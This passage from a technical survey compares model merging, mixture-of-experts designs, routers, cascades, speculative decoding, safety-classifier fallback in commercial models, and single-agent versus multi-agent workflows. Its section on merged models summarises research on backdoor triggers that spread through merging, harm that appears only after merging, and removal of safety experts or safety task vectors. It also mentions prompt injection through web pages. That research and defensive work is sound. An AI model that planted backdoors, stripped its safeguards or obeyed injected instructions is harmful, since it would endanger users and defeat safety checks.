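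### FlexOlmo and its successors

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the joint stage. They had in mind organisations such as hospitals and banks, which hold useful text that they cannot share. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A developer trains a public model on text that anyone may use. In the experiments it had 7 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and turns every feed-forward network into two identical experts. The owner keeps one expert and the attention layers frozen, and trains the other expert on the private text, together with that expert's row in the router's matrix.
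3. The developer collects the private experts and stacks their rows into one complete router. From then on, the model chooses experts as any mixture-of-experts model does.

Each private expert learns to work with the same frozen public expert, so it also works reasonably well with the other private experts, even though they were not trained together. The average benchmark score was 46.7 with this preparation and 38.8 without it.

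The router has a related weakness. Each private row was trained only against the public row, so the training doesn't establish how two private experts compare. Shi and colleagues lower a private expert's score so that the router prefers it only when it beats the public expert by a margin. They can also tune the router briefly on public text that resembles the private data.

With experts for general web text, mathematics, educational text and code, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. Plain averaging of the separately trained models scored 39.6, and an ensemble of them scored 43.4. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, which covered only half of the data, and 51.5 with twice as much computation. FlexOlmo's score was therefore modestly lower, by 3.7 points, than that of the longer joint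 training run.

The version with all eight experts scored 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41%, but the averages in their own tables give about 30% for four experts and 24% for eight. They also simulated all the data owners by dividing mostly public text into sets such as news and Reddit posts. The experiments therefore test the training method but not how real organisations would cooperate.

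When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from FlexOlmo, news writing got worse and other tasks hardly changed. Because an owner's text affects only that owner's expert and router row, deleting both removes its influence entirely. With the optional router tuning, the removal is slightly less complete, because a classifier that has seen the private text selects the public samples used for tuning. Keeping the text with its owner does not make it perfectly private. Given the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for the public model and 1.6% for a separate mathematics model.

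Two 2026 projects build on the design. The first, *FlexMoRE* (2026), by researchers in Denmark, replaces most full-size experts with low-rank versions, which store a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million numbers, while a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,000 matrix have 20,000 in total. According to *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a post by the Allen Institute for AI, which developed FlexOlmo, the best configuration outperformed a baseline of full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. The Danish team hopes that users will eventually download only the languages and subjects they need.

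Morrison and colleagues extended the approach to post-training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. FlexOlmo's strict freezing did not work here. An expert for tool use scored 20.3 with all shared layers frozen, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no such training. It scored 46.4 when the researchers let it adjust the layers that read and write tokens.

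Morrison and colleagues used reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, rewarding the model for answers that software can check. This required unfreezing the attention layers too, so each expert had its own version of the shared layers, and they averaged these versions. Finally, they trained only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data. Their model, BAR, scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained from an early stage on all the data.

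BAR is partly merged and partly modular. Replacing its code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category's score by more than two points. But deleting the mathematics expert would leave traces of its training in the averaged attention layers, unless the developer had kept the original layers and averaged them again without the mathematics expert's.

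### How many parts the result has

Li and colleagues also averaged their eight specialists into one model, using weights suited to each kind of text. At the largest size this reached a perplexity of 13.4 on the kinds of text the specialists had trained on, compared with 13.0 for the ensemble. One set of training runs can therefore yield eight removable models or a single model from which nobody can extract a specialist. The methods compare as follows:

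| Method | What contributors train separately | Joint training afterwards | What runs | Can one contribution come out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | Whole models | None | One model | No |
| Branch-Train-Merge, as an ensemble | Whole models | None | Several models | Yes, if the seed model never saw the data |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Whole models | All parameters | One mixture-of-experts model | The expert can, but not its data's influence |
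| FlexOlmo | Experts and router rows | None, or the router only | One mixture-of-experts model | Yes |
| BAR | Experts and some shared layers | The router only | One mixture-of-experts model | Mostly, though traces stay in the shared layers |

The number of contributors to a model is weak evidence of how many parts it has at run time, and joint training does not determine that number either. *EMO* (2026) describes another mixture-of-experts model, which Ai2 trained as one network from start to finish. Yet a user can keep only 12.5% of its experts for a given task and get nearly the full model's performance.

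A part can be removable without being an agent. FlexOlmo's experts were trained separately and may have different owners, but while the model runs they are no more independent than the experts in Qwen3. The specialists in a Branch-Train-Merge ensemble are closer to agents, since each reads the whole text with its own attention layers and could answer alone. In the ensemble, however, they influence only the next token.

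### Harmful behaviour in merged models

Merging models may also pass on their flaws. According to Choudhary and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones (models trained to behave safely) can compromise the safety of the merged model.

Some of the loss is dilution. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned models, each with its own base model, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model alone, which the public can already download. The results for the two models fit this claim, but averaging does not guarantee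 it, because a blend of two networks can behave like neither of them, as the |x| example shows.

Merging can also damage one safety skill while preserving another. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to grade medical prompts on four levels of harmfulness, and another copy to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). They merged the two with four standard methods. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of the jailbreaks, nearly as many as the 88% refused by the copy trained for that task. Accuracy at grading harm fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, worse than guessing at random among the four levels.

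Choudhary and colleagues blame the size of the task vectors. The refusal and grading vectors point in almost unrelated directions, but the refusal vector is four to five times as long in every layer, so even half of it outweighs the whole grading vector. To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, which greatly shortened its task vector. The models merged by three of the four methods still scored at most 10.5% on grading, and the fourth scored 20% but refused only 29% of jailbreaks.

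They read this as support for their explanation. It seems at least as consistent with a simpler one, that grading needs its full update and fails at half strength whatever else is in the blend. Merging the grading model with the unmodified Gemma would help to distinguish the two explanations, but they do not report doing so. Their results also suggest that inspecting a merged model's internals may not show whether it has kept a skill. Each method kept between 49% and 65% of the attention heads that the grading model relied on, but the merged models still lost the ability to grade.

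Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem. An attacker can plant a backdoor during training, which makes the model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) reports that triggers aimed at one task spread to others after merging. For one type of attack, the average success rate on tasks the attacker had not targeted was 56% in individual models and 70% in merged ones. For another type, the rates were 40% and 59%. An attacker can also make the harm appear only after merging. In experiments with nine language models, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports harmful response rates of up to 85.4% in merged models whose parents had each passed as safe.

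Testing the parent models therefore can't replace testing the merged model, and ordinary tests can miss some of the merged model's failures. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes replies from naively merged models that stay below a toxicity classifier's threshold but have drifted away from the safety-trained parent on other measures. It proposes a merging method that explicitly limits this drift. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that subtracting the task vector of safety training from a safety-trained model can make it unsafe again.

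Removable experts make some of this easier to handle, because a developer can delete a contributor's expert that misbehaves. Shi and colleagues suggest that an operator could switch on an expert trained on toxic text for toxicity research and leave it off for the general public. But a user with access to the files can delete a safety expert just as easily. BAR scored 94.0 on safety benchmarks with its safety expert, and 74.9 when Morrison and colleagues built it without one.

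## Cascades, routers and products made of several models

A developer can also keep each model intact and write ordinary software that chooses which one answers. This router assigns whole questions to models, rather than single tokens. Some of the best-known AI products work this way, and their makers often sell the combination under a single model's name.

### Four ways to combine whole models

- A cascade asks a cheap model first and passes the question to a more expensive one only if the cheap answer fails some test.
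- A router reads the question and picks one model, which answers it.
- An ensemble puts the question to several models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. In a mixture-of-agents, another model does the combining by reading the drafts and writing a final answer.
- A fallback lets one model answer by default and gives the question to another in set cases, such as when a safety filter objects.

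Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per answer and a large one costs 20:

| Arrangement | When the software chooses | Mean cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | Never | 20 |
| Cascade that accepts 70% of the small model's answers | After the small model has answered | 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 |
| Router that sends 70% of questions to the small model | Before any model has answered | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 |
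| Mixture-of-agents: both models draft, the large one combines | Never | 1 + 20 + 20 = 41 |
| Fallback: the small model replaces the large one for 10% of questions | When the set case arises | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 18.1 |

These figures leave out the cost of the router and the acceptance test, and are calculated as if a question the large model declines costs nothing.

### How accurate a cascade is

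A cascade is cheaper than the large model alone if it accepts more than 5% of the small model's answers, since 1 + 20(1 − a) is less than 20 when the accepted share a is above 0.05. Its accuracy depends on which answers it accepts.

In this example, the small model gets 75 of 100 questions right. The large model gets the same 75 right and 15 of the other 25, so it scores 90%. Each test below accepts 70 of the small model's answers and passes the other 30 questions to the large model, so the mean cost is 7 in every row.

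| Acceptance test | Accepted answers that are right | Right answers from the large model on the other 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts at random | 52.5 | 27 | 79.5% |
| Accepts answers that are right 90% of the time | 63 | 22.8 | 85.8% |
| Accepts only right answers | 70 | 20 | 90% |

As the test improves, the large model does worse on the leftover questions because they are harder. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the large model would still get 27 of the 30 right with the perfect test, and the cascade would reach 97%, well above the large model alone. Real mistakes probably overlap a good deal, since questions that one model gets wrong are often hard for another.

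The same pair of models at the same price can therefore be right anywhere from 79.5% to 97% of the time, so a developer who knows each model's score still has to test the cascade to learn its accuracy.

Software can check code by running it against a set of tests, which comes fairly close to a perfect acceptance test. Nothing similar exists for legal advice or an essay, so developers train a scorer or rely on the small model's own confidence. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) trained a scorer for *FrugalGPT*, an early cascade of commercial language models. They reported that it could match the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. The accuracy gain was possible only because cheaper models were right on some questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

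### Routers between models

A router has to predict which model will do well before any of them has answered. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Ong and colleagues trained routers on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The routers chose between GPT-4 and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, and in some tests they cut costs by more than half without losing quality. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so after a router sent it a question, 32 more routers inside it picked experts.

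Choosing one model per question works less well for a team of agents than for a question that needs one answer, because browsing the web, writing code and summarising may each need a different model. Developers usually assign these models by hand. In OWL-Workforce, an open-source agent system, the web-browsing agent always runs on GPT-4o. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *EvoRoute* that this system costs up to $3 per task on average, and that such systems take 40 minutes to answer some simple queries.

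Their alternative picks a model before every step. The software keeps a record of past steps, with the model used, the cost, the time taken and whether the step and the whole task succeeded. It then works as follows:

1. It collects the records that share the agent's role, resemble its instruction or involve the same tools.
2. It averages each model's success, cost and time over those records, and drops any model that another one matches on all three measures and beats on at least one.
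3. It chooses among the rest by Thompson sampling. For each model it draws random values from the range that the record makes plausible, so a model with a short record still gets tried.

Suppose one model succeeds 80% of the time for 10 cents in 30 seconds, another 70% of the time for 2 cents in 10 seconds, and a third 65% of the time for 3 cents in 15 seconds. The software drops only the third, because the second is better on all three measures. It keeps the first because that model has the highest success rate.

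Zhang and colleagues report performance up to 10.3% higher than that of the same agent systems on fixed models, at about 20% of the cost and nearly three times the speed. These are best cases from five benchmarks. Filling the record requires running tasks several times in advance, so the net saving depends on how many later tasks use it.

Step-by-step routing lets an agent run on different base models. A browsing agent, for example, keeps its role, instructions and history while the parameters behind it change from one step to the next.

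Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Position* that routing between specialists beats any single model. They assume that real tasks fall into K kinds, each depending on at most d variables, far fewer than the D variables of the raw input. With N training examples, the error of a single model then shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D), and the combined error of K specialists as K × N^(−1/d). If D = 10, d = 2, K = 5 and N is one million, the errors are about 0.25 and 0.005 respectively.

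This comparison depends mostly on its assumptions. The single model's formula assumes the model can't discover that its inputs fall into kinds, the sort of thing neural networks are good at. The specialists' formula assumes a router that makes almost no mistakes. A router that added 0.05 of error would make the specialists' total eleven times larger, though still well below 0.25.

Liao and colleagues also argue that a single model has to compromise between tasks. If one task has the loss (θ − 1)² and another has (θ + 1)², a shared parameter settles at 0 and has a loss of 1 on each task, while two specialized models both reach zero loss. But they derive their error formulas for models with enough parameters to fit every training example, and a model that large can fit the tasks with little compromise.

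In their formula for a routed system, the router picks one function and returns its output. The formula would also describe a mixture-of-experts layer that selects a single expert, a connection they discuss. If their argument succeeds, it supports using specialised parts but doesn't establish whether those parts should be agents.

### Ensembles, mixture-of-agents and compound systems

An ensemble gains accuracy when its members make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them are right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, a majority vote is right 70% of the time and takes three times as much compute as one model.

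*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), by Junlin Wang and colleagues, replaced the vote with layers of models. Every model in a layer reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one, and a final model writes the reply. A combination of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model judges chat answers, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%. The name and layered diagram recall a mixture-of-experts network, but the combining model here reads finished answers and can discard one that looks wrong, whereas a mixture-of-experts layer adds its experts' vectors by formula.

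Zaharia and colleagues (2024) named the wider family "compound AI systems" in *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*, a post on a University of California, Berkeley blog. A compound AI system handles a task with several interacting components, which may be repeated calls to a model, search tools or other programs. The term is broader than "collective system" as used here, since it includes a single model with a search engine.

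"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" argues that better system design often improves results faster than more training. In its example, tripling a model's training budget raises the share of programming-contest problems it solves from 30% to 35%, while sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%.

### Speculative decoding: two models with one model's output

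Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small "draft" model guess its next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single forward pass, which works because a transformer computes its predictions for every position of a given text at once. The two models have separate parameters and often separate training, but the output has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.

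Let p(x) be the probability that the large model gives to token x, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives it. The procedure for one token is:

1. Draw a token x from the draft model's probabilities q.
2. Keep it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
3. If it is rejected, draw a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The large model's probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) and the draft model's are (0.8, 0.2).

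- The draft proposes A 80% of the time. The software keeps A with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so an accepted A occurs 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time.
- The draft proposes B 20% of the time. Since 0.4/0.2 is more than 1, the software always keeps it, which gives 20%.
- The remaining 20% are rejected A's. For A, max(0, 0.6 − 0.8) is 0, and for B, max(0, 0.4 − 0.2) is 0.2, so the replacement is always B.

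In total, A appears 60% of the time and B appears 20% + 20% = 40% of the time, which are the large model's probabilities.

The same reasoning works for any p and q. A token x is proposed and kept with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q), which equals Σ max(0, p − q) because the probabilities in p sum to 1. That sum is also the number that turns the replacement weights into probabilities, so the two cancel, and a replacement x occurs with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two routes gives

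min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

The identity holds however bad the draft model is. A poor draft causes more rejections and a slower reply, but it can't change the probabilities of the text. The guarantee requires the software to know the true q, and it fails if an engineer loosens the acceptance rule to gain speed.

In the example, the software keeps a drafted token 80% of the time. If that rate held for every token and the draft model proposed four at a time, each pass of the large model would produce (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) described the method and reported that it made a large translation and summarisation model two to three times faster.

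Speculative decoding resembles a cascade, since a small model produces output first and a test decides whether to keep it. But the large model still evaluates every token, so the method saves time but not computation. When a cascade accepts the small model's answer, it doesn't run the large model, so it can return text that the large model would almost never write.

Speculative decoding runs two networks that exchange tokens, so it is two models by a count of parameter sets or running processes. But someone can predict its answers by treating it as the large model alone, and every test of the large model's answers also applies to the pair. The capability lies in a single model, so "monolithic" is the better label.

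### GPT-5 and its router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* calls it "a unified system" made of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them in real time. The router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included how often users switched models by hand and how often answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over.

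The card lists six labels under the GPT-5 name and matches each with an earlier product. For example, the fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3. Five of the labels are models, and the sixth, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is a setting of the reasoning model that uses parallel computing while it answers. OpenAI had mostly replaced a menu of separately named models with one name and a router, and it planned to combine the models' abilities in a single model "in the near future".

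Users objected within a week of the launch. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) covered the complaints but also suggested that routing might be the future of AI. Four months later, OpenAI withdrew the router from most of its users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note of December 11 about "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan. Those users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model of a newer generation, by default.

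Accounts of why OpenAI rolled back the router differ. Gizmodo's headline points to cost. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief summary of the episode, points to a fall in daily use, because people preferred quick answers to better ones. According to the same summary, the router had raised the share of free users on reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept it. Both motives may have played a part, since reasoning models are slow as well as expensive. Free users could still pick a separate reasoning model by hand, so OpenAI had not yet reached the single model it had planned. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), both of the original GPT-5 models would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

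The system card reports evaluations model by model and concentrates on gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also classified risk by model, treating gpt-5-thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. These results describe the components accurately, but the quality of the product also depends on the router. If the reasoning model scored 90 on some test and the fast model 70, the product would score 71.4 if the router sent a random 7% of questions to the reasoning model. A good router would raise that score by choosing the questions on which the reasoning model helps most, and OpenAI could quickly change the score by adjusting the router.

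### Claude Opus 5.5 and its fallback

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, comes with safety classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous uses. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers can have declined requests sent automatically to another Claude model. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch, so an overloaded server returns an error. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted replacements for Opus 5.5, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8.

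The fallback sends risky questions to an older and weaker model because that model can do less harm with them, whereas a cascade sends only the hard questions to a stronger model, to save money on the easy ones.

The detection involves further models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article about Opus 5, describes a probe that reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and the output. <br>

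The checks cover everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger a fallback as easily as the user's own words, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the same cybersecurity policy, with a temporarily wider safety margin while Anthropic works to reduce false alarms.

The switch can happen in the middle of an answer. If the developer is streaming the reply to the user, Opus 4.8 continues from the text that Opus 5.5 has already produced, without seeing Opus 5.5's private reasoning. For about an hour afterwards, the software may send requests in that conversation straight to Opus 4.8. The response always names the model that served it and marks the handover, so the developer can tell which model wrote what, but the user can tell only if the developer shows them.

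Products with different names can also share a main set of parameters. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that only Fable has the classifiers. Fable with its fallback is a single product but has at least two sets of parameters.

### What a score with fallback measures

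The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranks models by an index that combines ten tests. Its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives a score of 58, first among 212 models in its class, at an average of $5.98 per task. "Max" is the highest reasoning effort, and "with fallback" means that Anthropic's default replacement rules were on. The score therefore measures Opus 5.5 together with its classifiers and replacements. If Anthropic reduced the classifiers' false alarms, the score could change even if Opus 5.5's parameters stayed the same.

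Figures for Fable 5 show how much the replacement can matter. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on scientific questions. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, but ordinary sessions contain fewer questions about advanced biology than benchmarks do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% and fell back on 9% of the tasks. Opus 4.8 alone scored more than seven points lower.

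Suppose Opus 4.8 was right on 45% of the questions it took over. It then contributed about 4 of the 53 points, which leaves three defensible scores for Fable 5:

- 53% for the product as sold, with fallback;
- about 49% if every declined question counts as a failure;
- about 54% on the questions that Fable 5 answered itself.

The estimate is rough, since questions that trigger a safety classifier are unlikely to be of average difficulty. Still, the choice of rule changes the score by up to five points, nearly as much as the gap between Fable 5 and the next-best model.

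The problem is worse for tests of dangerous abilities. *Fallbacks*, a manual page for the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that a refusal without fallback typically scores zero, which looks the same as a failure. On a hacking test, where classifiers block requests most often, a run with fallback may mainly measure Opus 4.8, and a run without it may mainly count refusals. Neither run would show how well the newer model can hack. The institute's software therefore logs which model served each response, and evaluators can make a test stop with an error whenever a refusal occurs.

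Scores from different months need similar care. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave that model a score of 61 in July, also with fallback to Opus 4.8. The company changed the tests in its index before it scored Opus 5.5, so the later score of 58 does not show a decline.

### Several agents behind one model name

A customer who asks for one model by name may also get several agents, usually copies of that model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic presents Opus 5 as better than its predecessors at handing work to subagents without being told to. Early testers of Opus 5.5 reported a further improvement in delegation, according to Help Net Security. The swarms of Kimi K2.5 are another example.

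The number of agents then depends on the task and on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and runs its steps. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, for two of its tests of office work, but its top coding result for Opus 5 came from running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Such a result measures the model and harness together. The same model could score differently in a harness that allowed more subagents, or none.

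## Many agents that run on one model

Subagents that are copies of one model share their parameters and usually their operator, so only their contexts and tools separate them. If one copy could do every job in turn with the same results, it would be hard to argue that the team was more than one system.

### A proof that one agent can replace a team

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) contains a proof that one agent can do exactly that under certain conditions. The proof treats a team as a workflow, a graph with agents as its nodes. The links between them are program code that decides which agent acts next and what it receives. Each agent consists of a base model, a system prompt (standing instructions that define its role) and a set of tools. A workflow is homogeneous if all its agents have the same base model, and heterogeneous otherwise. The financial-report team is homogeneous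 if all four agents run on one model and becomes heterogeneous if agent D moves to another.

At each step, the code picks an agent, and the model receives that agent's system prompt together with the history so far. The model writes a message, and the code runs a tool if the message asks for one. The message and the tool's result then join the history. The single-agent version keeps one conversation and swaps in the system prompt of whichever agent should act next. Both versions give every possible transcript the same probability if three conditions hold:

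1. A tool always returns the same result for the same input.
2. The choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and the tool results.
3. The software picks tokens by a fixed rule, such as always taking the likeliest, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction on the steps. Both versions start with the same history, the user's task. Suppose their histories still match after t − 1 steps. By condition 2, both then choose the same agent and therefore the same system prompt. Since the model, prompt and history are the same, the computed probabilities are too, and condition 3 makes the next message identical. Condition 1 makes the tool's result identical. The histories therefore match after step t, and so after every step.

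Condition 3 is stricter than it needs to be. If the two versions sample their tokens independently, their transcripts will differ from run to run, but any given transcript is still as likely under one version as under the other.

The proof is sound. It depends mainly on the set-up's assumption that every agent reads the whole history, and otherwise uses little more than the fact that a model computes the same output from the same input. Under that assumption, the instances differ only in their system prompts, and "agent" is a name for the role that the model plays for one step.

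### The KV cache

A single conversation can also take less computation. In an attention layer, each position in the text has a key and a value, and later positions use the value if they match the key well. The key and value depend only on the text up to that position, so they stay the same when more text follows. Software stores them in a KV (key-value) cache instead of computing them again for every new token.

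Suppose a task description is 1,000 tokens long and four agents each write 500 tokens in turn, ignoring system prompts. Four instances without a shared cache read 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 tokens, or 7,000 in total. In a single conversation, the model reads the task and each of the first three messages once, for a total of 2,500 tokens. Both versions generate 2,000 tokens.

The software can reuse a stored key only if all the text before it is unchanged. A system prompt normally comes first in a conversation, so swapping it at each step, as in the proof, would make the cache useless for everything after it. In their experiments, the researchers therefore left the earlier text in place and added each new role's prompt at the end, as if a user had sent it.

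This preserves the cache but differs from the setup in the proof. When the model plays agent D, it now also reads the instructions for agents A, B and C, which can change its probabilities. Only an experiment can show whether the single agent still performs as well.

Separate instances can also save computation by sharing a cache. Mohamed, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Workload-Aware Caching for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an existing method, KVCOMM, that lets agents share cached keys and values even when their contexts begin differently. Sharing a cache is therefore a poor test of whether two agents are one. Agents can also send each other internal states instead of text.

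### How the single agent performed

Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Two programs, AFlow and OneFlow, designed the workflows. AFlow is an earlier method, and OneFlow, the researchers' own, favours fewer agents with longer prompts. The table gives average scores out of 100 from three runs.

| Benchmark | AFlow, team | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, team | OneFlow, one agent |
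|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

With OneFlow's workflows, the single agent matched or slightly beat the team on every benchmark. On HotpotQA, the single-agent and team versions cost exactly the same, which suggests that the original workflow already had only one agent.

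With AFlow's workflows, the single agent did worse on four of the six benchmarks. Its score on HotpotQA fell from 72.1 to 68.4, a drop far larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.2 points or less. That left it below the 71.1 that GPT-4o mini scored by answering the questions directly. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* concludes that the single agent matches or slightly exceeds the teams, which overstates its results with AFlow's workflows.

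One plausible cause is that many workflows contain an ensemble step. In a single conversation, the model reads its first answer before it writes the second, so the answers are not independent.

On HotpotQA, the single agent cut AFlow's cost from $1.44 to $0.53. The researchers calculated this saving from the finished transcripts, assuming an ideal cache, because they could not control OpenAI's cache.

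The measured speeds come from running Qwen-3 8B, an open model, on HumanEval. With a single agent, AFlow's score rose from 86.8% to 90.5%, about six more of the 164 problems, in about the same time. OneFlow's score hardly changed (87.0% to 87.4%), but each problem took 12% longer, and the system completed 31% fewer problems per second.

The same test shows how far real teams are from the proof's assumption. AFlow's single agent read 3,269 input tokens per problem, and the team read 2,302. The single agent read more because its history kept growing, while the agents in the team received less of the history.

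A small trial with a mixed team of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave no clear advantage over the best single-model teams. The researchers explain that one agent cannot stand in for a mixed team because different models cannot share a cache. A more basic obstacle is that a second model gives different probabilities for the same history, so the induction fails as soon as that model takes a turn.

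### What separate contexts add

Suppose one instance thinks of a number between 1 and 100 and another has to guess it. If one model plays both roles in a single conversation, the guesser can read the number before it guesses. Software can hide the number whenever the model plays the guesser, but the model then works with two contexts, which makes two instances by the definition used here.

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) draws the boundary in much the same place. Li turns each agent into a "skill", a description and a set of instructions that a single agent can choose to follow. This works if the agents share one history, run on the same model and can take turns without losing information. A pipeline meets these conditions, as does a writer who revises after a critic's comments, but agents that have private information or must answer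 independently do not.

Li also excludes debates because the debaters have opposed objectives. This seems too strict. If both debaters read the whole debate and take turns, all three conditions hold, and one model can reproduce the transcript by writing both sides in a single conversation. Opposed instructions to copies of one model raise questions about goals, but they don't prevent this.

In Li's tests with GPT-4o mini, a single agent replaced three or four model calls with one and used about half as many tokens. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on GSM8K and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. Both versions scored 100% on HumanEval, but Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, so the score is weak evidence that the programs worked. The HotpotQA result is also the opposite of AFlow's on the same benchmark with the same model. The effect of merging a team into one agent evidently depends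 on the team's design and on how the developer combines the roles.

Folding a large team into one agent causes another problem, because that agent has to pick the right skill from many. Li built artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o chose correctly over 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similarity between skills caused much of the difficulty. With 20 clearly different skills the choice was always right, but with ten pairs of similar skills accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. Sorting the skills into categories and choosing in stages helped. A team can have the same problem if its coordinator must choose among 200 agents.

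Working in parallel saves time. If agent B has ten company filings to read at two minutes each, ten copies finish in two minutes, while one agent needs twenty. Software could produce the same answers one at a time by hiding the earlier answers each time, so getting them doesn't require a team. But the time saved can determine whether a job is finished by its deadline.

Giving agents separate tools mostly restricts what each one can do. A single agent with all the tools could still simulate the team. But in the financial-report team, agent B reads web pages and cannot run code, while agent D runs code and does not read web pages. A malicious instruction on a web page therefore has to get through agent C's extraction of the figures to reach D. A single agent with both tools could read the instruction and act on it directly.

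### When a team does better

#### The information argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should have the advantage when both arrangements get the same amount of thinking. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents pass to each other. The messages are computed from C, so a theorem known as the data processing inequality applies:

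I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose four answers are equally likely and C determines which one is right. C then carries two bits of information about the answer. If the message only narrows the answer to the first two options, it carries one bit, and the best possible guess is right half the time.

Tran and Kiela show that the same ordering holds for errors. The lowest achievable error with C is never higher than with the message M, because someone who has C can always write M and then do whatever the reader of M would have done.

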